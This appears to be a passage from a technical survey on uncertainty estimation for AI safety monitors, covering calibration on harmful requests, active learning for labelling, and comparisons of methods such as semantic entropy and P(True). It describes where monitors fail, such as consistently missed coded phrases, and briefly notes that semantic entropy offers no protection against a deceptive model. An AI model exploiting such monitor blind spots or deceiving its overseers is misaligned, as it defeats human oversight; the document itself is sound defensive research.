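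Even when the data are alike, a method can meet an average guarantee and still fail completely on a small group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that is always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%, which meets a 90% guarantee exactly. Safety monitoring is an extreme case. If 1% of requests are harmful, a monitor that calls every request harmless is right 99% of the time, so it passes any test that requires overall accuracy of 99% or less.

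Uncertainty-based escalation does not automatically correct this. *OmniMed-Jev* cites work in which abstention harmed patients with under-represented conditions because the model was miscalibrated for them, although its overall calibration error looked small. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compared ten ways of choosing which cases to defer and measured how many rare, critical cases the model missed among those it kept. Deferring on uncertainty about the critical classes scored 0.285, against 0.436 for deferring on total epistemic uncertainty (lower is better). The overall error from deferring on critical-class uncertainty was only slightly higher than that of the best general methods.

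The direct remedy is to calibrate on harmful cases separately. An operator with 99 labelled harmful requests can set the threshold at the lowest score among them and pass only requests that score below it. By the same counting argument, a new harmful request of the same kind then has at most a 1% chance of getting through. With fewer than 99 examples, no useful threshold can guarantee this. For 90% confidence that a threshold fixed in advance misses at most 1% of harmful requests, the operator needs 230 harmful examples and must catch all of them. Each category of harm that needs its own guarantee needs this many examples of its own, and no method can extend the guarantee to every possible input.

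## Theory: which examples are worth labelling

Escalating a request improves one verdict, while a label used for training can improve the verdict on every similar request that arrives later. The value of a training label therefore depends on how much it changes the monitor.

Active learning usually starts from a pool of unlabelled examples. An operator might have ten million logged requests and enough money to label five thousand of them. The procedure is a loop:

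1. Train the monitor on the labels collected so far, which at the start may be a small random sample.
2. Run the monitor over the unlabelled pool and give each request an acquisition score, a number meant to predict how much its label would help.
3. Buy labels for the requests with the highest scores.
4. Add these labels to the training set and go back to step 1.

The operator stops when the money runs out or when the error on a separate random test sample no longer falls.

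### How many labels a good choice can save

Theorists measure how much labelling an algorithm needs by its label complexity, which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) defines as the number of label queries the algorithm makes. The textbook example is a threshold on a line. Suppose requests lie evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, all those above some unknown point are harmful, all those below it are harmless, and annotators never make mistakes. A label for the request at 0.5 shows which half contains the threshold. The next label, at 0.25 or 0.75, halves the range again. After 10 labels the range is 1/1,024 wide, so any threshold inside it misjudges less than 0.1% of requests. If the requests are instead chosen at random, the threshold could be anywhere between the highest harmless one and the lowest harmful one, and shrinking that gap to 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels. For a target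 error of $\varepsilon$, repeated halving needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, compared with on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ for random selection.

The search can tolerate occasional annotation mistakes if several annotators label each request. A single wrong label can send it into the wrong half, but if annotators are wrong 10% of the time, independently of each other, taking the majority of seven labels per request cuts the error per step to about 0.3%. The search then needs 70 labels and succeeds about 97% of the time. Ambiguity is a harder problem, because if requests near the threshold resemble the lock question, labels become more random as the search approaches it, and a majority vote on a request that splits annotators 50–50 carries no information.

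The general results for noisy labels are weaker. According to *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014), the first general algorithm that tolerated noise had exponential savings for thresholds only while the target error was large compared with the noise. *Activized Learning* (2011) constructed noisy problems in which random labelling and active learning both need on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels. On these problems, active learning can still save a constant factor. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* proved that with noisy labels the leading term in the number of labels is always smaller for active learning, by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available classifier, so the saving is greatest when some available classifier is nearly perfect.

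The gain is smaller for richer models, even without noise. Suppose the harmful requests fill a short interval somewhere on the scale, containing 0.1% of traffic. The learner then needs on the order of 1,000 labels just to find the first harmful request, however it chooses what to label. Once it has found one, it can use binary search to locate each end of the interval with a dozen or so more labels. A safety team looking for a rare kind of misuse faces much the same problem.

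The disagreement coefficient captures the difference between these two problems. Some classifiers differ from the best one on at most a share $r$ of requests. A request is disputed if at least one of these classifiers differs from the best one on it. The coefficient is the largest possible ratio of the share of disputed requests to $r$. For thresholds it is at most 2, because the disputed requests lie within $r$ on either side of the best threshold. For very short intervals it is very large, because a short interval can sit anywhere, so every request is disputed. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) confirms that logarithmic label complexity is achievable without noise as long as this coefficient is bounded. There is no such guarantee for large neural networks, and Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*,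 measured a lift of only 1–4% from active learning over random selection.

### Rules for choosing examples

Uncertainty sampling is the simplest acquisition rule. It picks the requests the current monitor is least certain about, which for a harm score means those scored closest to 0.5. It needs only one model, but it will keep selecting the lock question for labelling even though no label will change its score.

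Query by committee avoids some of this waste. The operator trains several models on the same labels, with some variation between them, and buys labels for the requests on which their outputs differ most. If all the models output 0.5 for a request, they agree, so the operator skips that request.

Expected information gain formalizes the same idea. It picks the request whose label would, on average, most reduce uncertainty about which model is right. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced the version now in common use, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

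The gain looks hard to compute, because a neural network can have billions of parameters, but a short derivation avoids the problem. Let $\theta$ stand for the committee member that is right, with all members equally likely at first, and let $Y$ be the unknown label. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. One can add up the uncertainty about $\theta$ and $Y$ together in either order:

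$$H(\theta)+H(Y\mid\theta)=H(Y)+H(\theta\mid Y).$$

Rearranging gives

$$H(\theta)-H(\theta\mid Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid\theta).$$

The left side is the expected information gain, the average drop in uncertainty about $\theta$ once the label arrives. The right side requires only the members' outputs. If the $M$ members output the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, with average $\bar p$, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}}+\underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

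The last term, the mutual information between label and model, is the BALD score. Researchers commonly interpret the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for active learning.

If all four members of a committee output 0.5 for a request, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. If two members output 0.05 and two output 0.95 for another request, the average and total entropy are the same, but each member's entropy is only about 0.29 bits, so the disagreement is about 0.71 bits. Uncertainty sampling ranks the two requests equally, while BALD selects only the second, because its label would show which pair of members predicted better.

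*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* criticised the BALD score as a poor long-run forecast of how much uncertainty more data would remove. In the paper's simulations, the score came closer to how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. This short-run quantity is more relevant to active learning, which collects labels a few at a time. In experiments, selecting examples by BALD score produced better training sets than selecting them by total entropy, even where total entropy was the better long-run forecast.

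### Weighting uncertainty by the harm at stake

Entropy weighs all mistakes equally, but some matter more to a safety team. The subtraction behind BALD also works for the expected-loss measure of uncertainty that *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes. With the earlier losses of 100 for a missed harm and 5 for a false alarm, an operator who can only pass or block has an expected loss of the smaller of $100p$ and $5(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of harm. The potential reduction in loss from labels is the expected loss at the committee's average $p$, minus the average loss if the operator knew which member was right.

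| Invented request | Outputs of the four members | Disagreement (bits) | Expected loss now | Expected loss knowing the right member | Potential saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Slang | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.71 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Pathogen | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.30 | 0.13 | 4.59 | 1.63 | 2.96 |

BALD ranks the slang request far above the pathogen request, but at these costs a label for the slang request cannot change the operator's decision, because blocking is the better action at both 0.05 and 0.95. A label for the pathogen request could change it, because the operator should pass if the members that output 0.01 are right and block if the remaining member is right. The slang request's potential savings are zero only at some costs, and the pathogen request's lead in potential savings is less sensitive to the exact costs. If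 a false alarm cost 10, the potential savings would be 2.25 for the slang request and 5.75 for the pathogen request.

When a monitor sorts requests into many categories, the operator can instead count only the disagreement about dangerous ones. *Not Just How Much, But Where* approximates the mutual information by a sum over categories, where category $k$ contributes about $\mathrm{Var}(p_k)/(2\bar p_k)$. Dividing by the average probability $\bar p_k$ makes the score sensitive to rare categories. If members' outputs have a standard deviation of 0.02 for each of two categories, one with an average probability of 0.01 contributes 50 times as much as one with an average of 0.5. Summing over only the dangerous categories leaves out disagreement about, for example, which kind of mild rudeness a request contains. The method was designed for deferral, but the same score could rank requests for labelling.

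Weighting the disagreement doesn't help when every committee member misses the same danger. If every member outputs 0.001 for a new kind of attack, the disagreement is zero, and it remains zero however large the weight.

### Batches and outliers

BALD assumes that the operator retrains after every label. Retraining a large network that often takes too long, so operators buy labels in batches. The top-scoring requests are often near-copies of each other. *BatchBALD* (2019) attributes this redundancy to adding up individual scores, and scores the batch jointly instead.

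The committee of four shows how much double counting this prevents. Take two near-identical slang requests on which the same two members output 0.05 and the other two output 0.95. Each request scores 0.71 bits, for a total of 1.43, but their joint information is only 0.88 bits because the first label already provides most of the information the second would. Even a hundred copies would together give at most 1 bit, enough to identify which half of the committee is right. Another remedy ignores uncertainty and picks a set of examples so that everything in the pool is close to at least one of them. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) cites evidence that such coverage methods can outperform uncertainty-based ones for neural networks.

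Outliers also waste labels. Committee members may disagree strongly about a page of corrupted text, but few future requests will resemble it, so its label improves few future verdicts. BALD can still choose such a page because it measures information about the model, not about future requests. An operator can instead score each candidate by how much its label would reveal about the right verdicts on a sample of real requests. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that this can work better than BALD. Some information about parameters has no bearing on verdicts, because many different parameter settings can compute the same function. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* points out that uncertainty about the parameters can therefore remain after the function is fully known.

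### The biased sample that active selection leaves

Active learning deliberately collects an unrepresentative set of labels, so a monitor's error rate measured on that set will be wrong, and a model trained on it may learn the wrong patterns. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer and Dasgupta (2008) warn that when no available classifier separates the data perfectly, many earlier algorithms might never find the best available one, even with unlimited labels. For example, if a monitor wrongly scores a whole group of harmful requests at 0.01, uncertainty sampling will never select them for labelling, because it selects requests scored near 0.5.

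Importance weighting corrects the bias. Instead of always taking the top scores, the operator labels each request $i$ with a known probability $P_i$, which may be high for uncertain requests but never zero. Each labelled request then counts $1/P_i$ times. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) gives the resulting estimate of the error rate over $n$ requests:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q_i}{P_i}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the monitor is wrong on } i],$$

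where $Q_i$ is 1 if the operator bought the label and 0 otherwise. Because $Q_i$ is 1 with probability $P_i$, the ratio $Q_i/P_i$ averages 1, and the estimate is right on average.

Suppose a pool has 9,000 easy requests, which the operator labels with probability 0.01, and 1,000 uncertain ones, labelled with probability 0.2. The annotators find one error in the 90 easy requests they label and 60 in the 200 uncertain ones. The raw error rate is 61 in 290, or 21%. If each error is weighted by the inverse of its request's labelling probability, the one from an easy request counts 100 times and those from uncertain requests count 5 times each. This gives an estimated 400 errors in 10,000 requests, or 4%.

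The correction also adds variance to the estimate. In this example, one more error among the easy requests would have raised the estimate from 4% to 5%. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) identifies this extra variance as a drawback of importance weighting even when the weights are exactly right. Raising the smallest $P_i$ reduces the variance but uses more labels on easy cases.

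The correction matters most for measuring error, and its benefit for training is less clear. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* found that the selection bias can help a flexible network with few labels, because it partly offsets overfitting. A safety team can therefore train on the chosen examples without weights and keep a separate random sample for testing.

### The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty

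Disagreement may not measure epistemic uncertainty, which is what the model does not know. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses instead of ignorance. For example, a learner that has seen no data might consider every probability of harm from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Under the formula, 0.72 bits of its uncertainty count as aleatoric and only 0.28 as epistemic. A learner that has narrowed the possibilities to "certainly harmless" and "certainly harmful" gets the maximum epistemic score of 1 bit, although it knows more.

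They also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. At the start of training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, they are then equal, so aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, however noisy the data are. In their experiments with image classifiers, estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell in three of four cases as the training set grew, although more data of the same kind cannot make the data less noisy.

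Other critics doubt that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have settled meanings. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* gives the example of fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. Some researchers call the remaining error aleatoric because more data will not remove it, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible model would. The post also reports experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tested. The supposedly epistemic scores predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as the aleatoric ones.

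Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the usual formula for epistemic uncertainty contradicts its usual definition as the uncertainty that more data can reduce. In a version of Young's example adapted to monitors, all the training requests are in English, and their labels are coin flips. Requests in another language are either all harmful or all harmless, with equal probability. By the formula, the uncertainty about a request in that language is entirely epistemic, yet no number of English labels reduces it, while one label in the other language removes it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce.

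Young's results also cast doubt on committee disagreement as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In a noisier version of the example, eight small networks trained on many simulated datasets all converged on the same hedged prediction. Their disagreement fell from 63% of the true epistemic uncertainty to 0.1%, while the true value stayed constant. Four members that all output 0.5 may therefore all lack the same information, in which case the operator would wrongly conclude that labels are useless.

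Defenders of the distinction reply that these failures discredit only particular formulas. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, quote Sale and colleagues, who attribute the alleged failures to "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". One alternative framework uses variance, which for the slang request splits a total of 0.25 into 0.0475 within members and 0.2025 between them. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this split on the grounds that it avoids the problems Wimmer and colleagues found. It does fix one. Beliefs spread evenly over 0.3 to 0.7 and over 0.45 to 0.85 are equally vague, and variance gives them the same epistemic score, while mutual information gives 0.04 and 0.08 bits. But the learner torn between 0 and 1 still has three times the between-member variance of the learner that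 knows nothing, so variance also scores conflict higher than ignorance.

Alamri and colleagues instead derive the competing measures from the choice of loss, so two measures can differ without either being wrong. Their derivation also contains a third term, the gap between the model and reality, which comparing ensemble members' outputs cannot reveal. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges the drawbacks of mutual information but keeps using it, partly because it has worked in active learning and in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

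When choosing examples to label, how well a measure has worked in practice matters more than what it is called, but Young's example is a reason not to skip every group of requests for which all the committee members predict 0.5. Labelling a small random sample from such a group can show whether the requests are ambiguous or the members all lack the same knowledge. If the requests really are harmful half the time, ten independent labels will all match in only about one in 500 samples.

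## Experiments on reading uncertainty from a model's answers

A committee of models requires several networks, but many operators have only one model, often a commercial one that returns little besides text. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate uncertainty from a single model's answers. Some methods use the probabilities of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model generates. Others compare several sampled answers, and still others ask the model to state its confidence. Nearly all the experiments use factual questions, mathematics or code, where answers are easy to grade, so they are only indirect evidence about harm monitoring.

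### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The sequence likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the answer. For an answer $s$ of $N$ tokens to a question $x$, its logarithm is

$$\log p(s\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x).$$

This needs no extra model calls, but the operator must have access to the token probabilities.

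The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a thirty-token answer 0.04. Length normalisation divides the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens, $N$, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, and gives 0.9 for both answers. But it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If 29 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the token that names a city has 0.3, the sequence likelihood is 0.22 but the geometric mean is 0.95. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that normalising assumes an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. In their tests, normalising had a large effect on a dataset that mixed short and long answers, and none on one where almost every answer was a few words long.

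Mean token entropy also accounts for the tokens that the model could have written but did not. It is the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position, averaged over the answer. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 at some position, the entropy there is 1 bit, whichever token appears in the text. To compute the mean, the operator needs all or most of the distribution at each position.

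All these scores mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content. If a model gives equal probability to "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", the scores show uncertainty even though both sentences mean the same thing.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Sampling methods put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how far the answers differ. The best known is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced. It works in three steps:

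1. Sample a number of answers, often ten.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A small model trained to recognise such implications checks both directions.
3. Add up the probability of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

If $p(c\mid x)$ is the share of probability that goes to meaning $c$, then

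$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,\log_2 p(c\mid x).$$

An operator without token probabilities can instead estimate each group's probability from its share of the samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this simpler version works about as well.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a certain bridge opened. Of ten sampled answers, six mean 1932, three mean 1934 and one means 1928. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. If all ten answers mean 1932 in different wordings, they form one group and the semantic entropy is 0. If no two answers match word for word, entropy over the literal strings is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, in both cases, so it doesn't separate disagreement about the date from differences in wording.

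Ten answers form 45 pairs, so the grouping takes at most 90 calls to the small model, two per pair. Kuhn and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which agreed with their own labels in 92.7% of cases on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Most of the added computation comes from generating ten answers instead of one. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy from the answering model's activations can avoid this.

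Grouping can go wrong when answers differ in precision. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers were "1 October 1998" and others were just "1998". The method put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

In these experiments, AUROC measures how well a score ranks wrong answers above right ones. With a 30-billion-parameter model, Kuhn and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.83 for semantic entropy on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied text. Counting the distinct meanings among ten samples gave 0.79 and 0.66. On the trivia questions, the samples had an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when the model's answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Across 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of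 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The models in both papers are long out of date, but later studies still use semantic entropy as a baseline.

Newer measures often skip the grouping. One, called Deg, averages how strongly the answers in each pair agree. In the bridge example, 46 of the 100 ordered pairs agree, counting each answer paired with itself. Because the entailment model outputs probabilities, two answers that partly overlap can count as partly agreeing.

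If a monitor can output only "harmful" or "harmless", its verdicts don't need to be grouped. An operator can sample ten verdicts, each after its own chain of reasoning, and use the fraction that are "harmful" as the score. Four "harmful" verdicts would give a score of 0.4.

### Confidence stated in words

The approach that takes the least compute is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer, which needs no extra call and works with any commercial model. One variant asks for several candidate answers, plus "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. This makes the model spread its confidence over alternatives instead of rating a single answer.

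P(True) combines self-assessment with token probabilities. The operator shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". The original version also lists other sampled answers in the prompt for comparison.

| Method | Access needed | Extra calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood, mean token entropy | Token probabilities | None |
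| Stated confidence | Text | None, or one if asked afterwards |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | One, plus any samples shown for comparison |
| Semantic entropy | Text, and token probabilities for the full version | Usually five to ten, plus comparisons by a small model |
| Deg and similar agreement scores | Text | Usually five to ten, plus comparisons by a small model |
| Stated confidence combined over samples | Text | About four |

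### Errors that the model repeats

Sampling reveals an error only if the model does not make it every time. Farquhar and colleagues restrict their claims to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data will repeat it in all ten samples, so the semantic entropy of its answers will be 0.

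Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, illustrate the problem of repeated wrong answers with a question about the capital of Australia. Nine of ten samples name Sydney and one names Canberra. The system declines to answer when the uncertainty score is above 0.58, but the basic score here is 0.55, so it would reply "Sydney". Their remedy raises the score when the largest group of answers looks fragile, for example because its members are scattered. Here it raises the score to 0.62, which is above the cut-off. But the adjustment works by multiplying the odds that correspond to the basic score, so it would have no effect if all ten samples named Sydney, because the basic score would then be 0.

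*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies semantic entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. This matches the formula for a committee, because resampling one model measures that model's own entropy, not its disagreement with other models. But the label fits the bridge question poorly, because the bridge opened in a specific year and better training data would resolve the uncertainty about it.

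This is a serious gap for a safety pipeline. If a monitor has learned that a coded phrase is innocent, it will return "harmless" ten times out of ten, and the pipeline will never escalate the request. Kuhn and colleagues also state that their method does not protect against a model capable of deception.

How many errors semantic entropy misses because the model repeats them depends on the model. Farquhar and colleagues counted repeated errors against semantic entropy, and it still beat the alternatives. They infer that arbitrary errors were a principal kind in the models of the time. Newer models may make a different mix of errors. In a 2026 comparison of four models by Wang and Zhang, semantic entropy had its lowest AUROC on GPT-5-mini on all three open-ended datasets, between 0.69 and 0.75. They suggest that this model varies its wording more, which makes similarity measures less reliable.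 Another possible explanation, which AUROC alone cannot distinguish from theirs, is that the model repeats a larger share of its remaining errors.

### Scores after instruction tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning raises calibration error. In a larger experiment, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared the confidence scores of base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on four datasets, from general knowledge to graduate-level science. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the confidence score was the probability of that letter.

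After instruction tuning, many models put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was right, which Müller and colleagues call polarisation. Mistral's models were the main exception. Reasoning models fell into two groups. The gpt-oss and Magistral models picked one option early in their reasoning and also put nearly all the probability on it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options in their reasoning and were mostly calibrated as well as base models, or better. The groups match the models' developers more closely than their size or architecture, which points to differences in training. But the developers have not published enough detail to show which training step is responsible.

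Polarisation can do more damage than ordinary overconfidence. An operator can rescale scores that are uniformly too high, as with the inflated monitor in the earlier example, but rescaling cannot recover differences between scores once they have disappeared. In a cascade, few of a polarised monitor's scores would fall in the escalation band, so it would decide nearly every request without escalating it.

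However, poorly calibrated scores may still rank cases well. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods. On trivia questions with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, P(True) had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53 but an AUROC of 0.86. Judging the methods by calibration alone would have ruled out one of the best rankings in that test.

### Recent comparisons of the methods

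Müller and colleagues also ran a test on long answers from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The models produced 685,000 responses to questions from five multiple-choice and three arithmetic datasets. Average length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic problems to 2,403 on the graduate-level science questions. All methods scored the same stored responses, so differences between methods could not come from differences in the answers.

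Of the four methods, only answer consistency, the share of ten sampled responses that reach the same conclusion, was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values that had little relation to accuracy, although the gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions. The polarisation of token probabilities distorted P(True). The fourth method adjusts each token's confidence for alternatives with the same meaning and then multiplies the confidences together, so the result is close to zero for long answers. For example, 1,000 tokens with a confidence of 0.99 each give a result of 0.00004.

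The multiple-choice part of this test resembles a monitor's task more closely than most question answering does. The model judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, rather than picking one, and it did so ten times per option, reasoning before each verdict. An operator could ask a monitor in the same way whether a request breaks a given rule. But the test's correct verdicts were matters of scientific fact, and judgements of harm may vary more from one attempt to the next or be wrong in the same direction more often.

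*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's text. It tested them on four models, using 500 questions from each of four datasets, three open-ended and one multiple-choice. The sampling methods used five samples per question. The table gives averages over the open-ended questions for some of the methods.

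| Method | Calls per question | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated once, after reasoning | 1 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Probabilities stated once for several candidates | 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Deg | 6 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Probabilities for several candidates, combined over samples | 5 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

Asking once for probabilities over several candidates did about as well as semantic entropy at a sixth of the number of calls. Sampling that same prompt five times did clearly better than either. (The ECE figures for semantic entropy and Deg are less reliable, because their raw scores are not probabilities and had to be converted with the help of 50 tuning examples.)

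Wang and Zhang, like Müller and colleagues, found that stated confidence was badly calibrated when the model gave a single number for a single answer. Their other results seem to contradict Müller and colleagues' advice against using stated confidence. But the best of these came from making the model compare alternatives and then resampling, so they rely partly on agreement between the sampled answers, which Müller and colleagues recommend. Wang and Zhang's questions also had short answers.

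Prompts that ask a model for its confidence can produce poorly calibrated estimates. SteerConf queries the model under instructions that range from very cautious to very confident and combines the results. Its average AUROC on the open-ended questions was 0.83, the highest of any method. But on the questions about a supplied text, GPT-5-mini answered 96% correctly and the method's ECE was 0.44. Wang and Zhang attribute the high ECE to the model's strong reaction to the most cautious instruction. GPT-5-mini is the newest closed model in any of these comparisons, and the stronger models released since may behave differently.

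In Ou and colleagues' comparison, Deg and a close relative had the best overall rank when models answered without reasoning first. Sequence likelihood, which requires no extra computation, came next. This rank averages seven measures over several models and tasks, and some individual results reverse the order by a wide margin. The table shows AUROC for four of the methods.

| Task and model | Sequence likelihood | Deg | Semantic entropy | P(True) |
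|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Trivia, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Programming, Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

On the same trivia questions, sequence likelihood scored 9 points higher than Deg with one model and 20 points lower with the other. P(True) depends on how well a model can assess its own answers, which the smallest Llama model could hardly do. On programming problems, both agreement methods did no better than chance, probably because an entailment model trained on ordinary sentences cannot tell whether two programs do the same thing. With only 164 problems, the figures in the last row are uncertain by about 0.05, but this does not change the conclusion.

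### Long answers with many claims

A page of text can be mostly right but wrong in a few places, so a single score for the whole page is of limited use. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that split a response into claims and score each one. Five models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 prompts about science and geography, with ten further samples for each prompt.

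The most dependable method was one of the simplest. For each claim in the original response, a small model estimates whether each of the ten samples implies it, and the average of these estimates is the claim's confidence. This method had the highest AUROC in three of the ten combinations of model and dataset and was within 0.01 of the best in the others. More elaborate methods that build a graph of claims and responses did about as well. The best AUROC in each combination was between 0.67 and 0.80, lower than the best results on short answers.

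A less direct method turns each claim into a question, has the model answer it several times, and measures how much the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues had used it to apply semantic entropy to biographies, but it did poorly in the newer comparison, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.65. Bouchard and colleagues explain the problem with the claim that the comedian Katherine Ryan was an actor. The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, so varied replies do not indicate an error, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" already contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues had split their biographies into larger pieces, which are easier to turn into questions.

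Scores that rank claims only moderately well can still be valuable when the system can delete doubtful claims. In one case, 72% of a model's claims were correct, and removing the less confident half raised this to about 90%. Most of the scores were poorly calibrated, with an ECE seldom below 0.1, so an operator could use them to decide which claims to check first but not to estimate how likely each one is to be false.

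A response contained about 25 claims, so checking each claim against ten samples takes about 250 comparisons by the small model. It also takes ten more full-length responses and a call to extract the claims. Comparing every claim with every claim in the samples would take about 6,250 comparisons. Using more than five samples brought almost no further improvement, and stopping at five would halve the number of comparisons and extra responses.

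### How the test affects the ranking

Answer length can distort a comparison of uncertainty measures through the grading. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was above 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the six words matches. The usual form of Rouge-L then gives $2/7$, or 0.29, so the correct answer counts as wrong. Such a grader fails longer answers more often, regardless of their content. Sequence likelihood also falls with length, so it would appear to predict errors even if it only tracked length. Kuhn and colleagues repeated their analysis with other grading rules, including exact matches, and their conclusions held.

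Grading can also favour a method when both use the same representation of answers. Karimi and colleagues represent each answer as a vector that encodes its meaning. They compute their uncertainty score from these vectors and also use them to grade, counting an answer as correct if its vector is close enough to that of the reference. If the vectors fail to distinguish two dates, the method will treat answers giving those dates as agreeing, and the grader will accept one date when the reference is the other. On trivia questions they report an AUROC of 0.88 for their method and 0.65 for token entropy, and part of that gap may come from using the same vectors for scoring and grading.

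Many recent studies use a language model as the grader. Wang and Zhang used GPT-5.1. Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the five models they tested, to compare claims with Wikipedia articles. Even unbiased grading errors can make an uncertainty score look worse than it is. If half of the answers are wrong and the grader mislabels a random 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one will have a measured AUROC of only 0.90. Müller and colleagues avoided this noise by using only multiple-choice and numerical questions, so their results are less informative about open-ended text.

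Sampling settings also affect the ranking. Kuhn and colleagues found that both semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy worked best at a temperature of 0.5, which makes the samples vary moderately. Earlier work had run entropy baselines at 1.0, which would have made them look weaker than they were.

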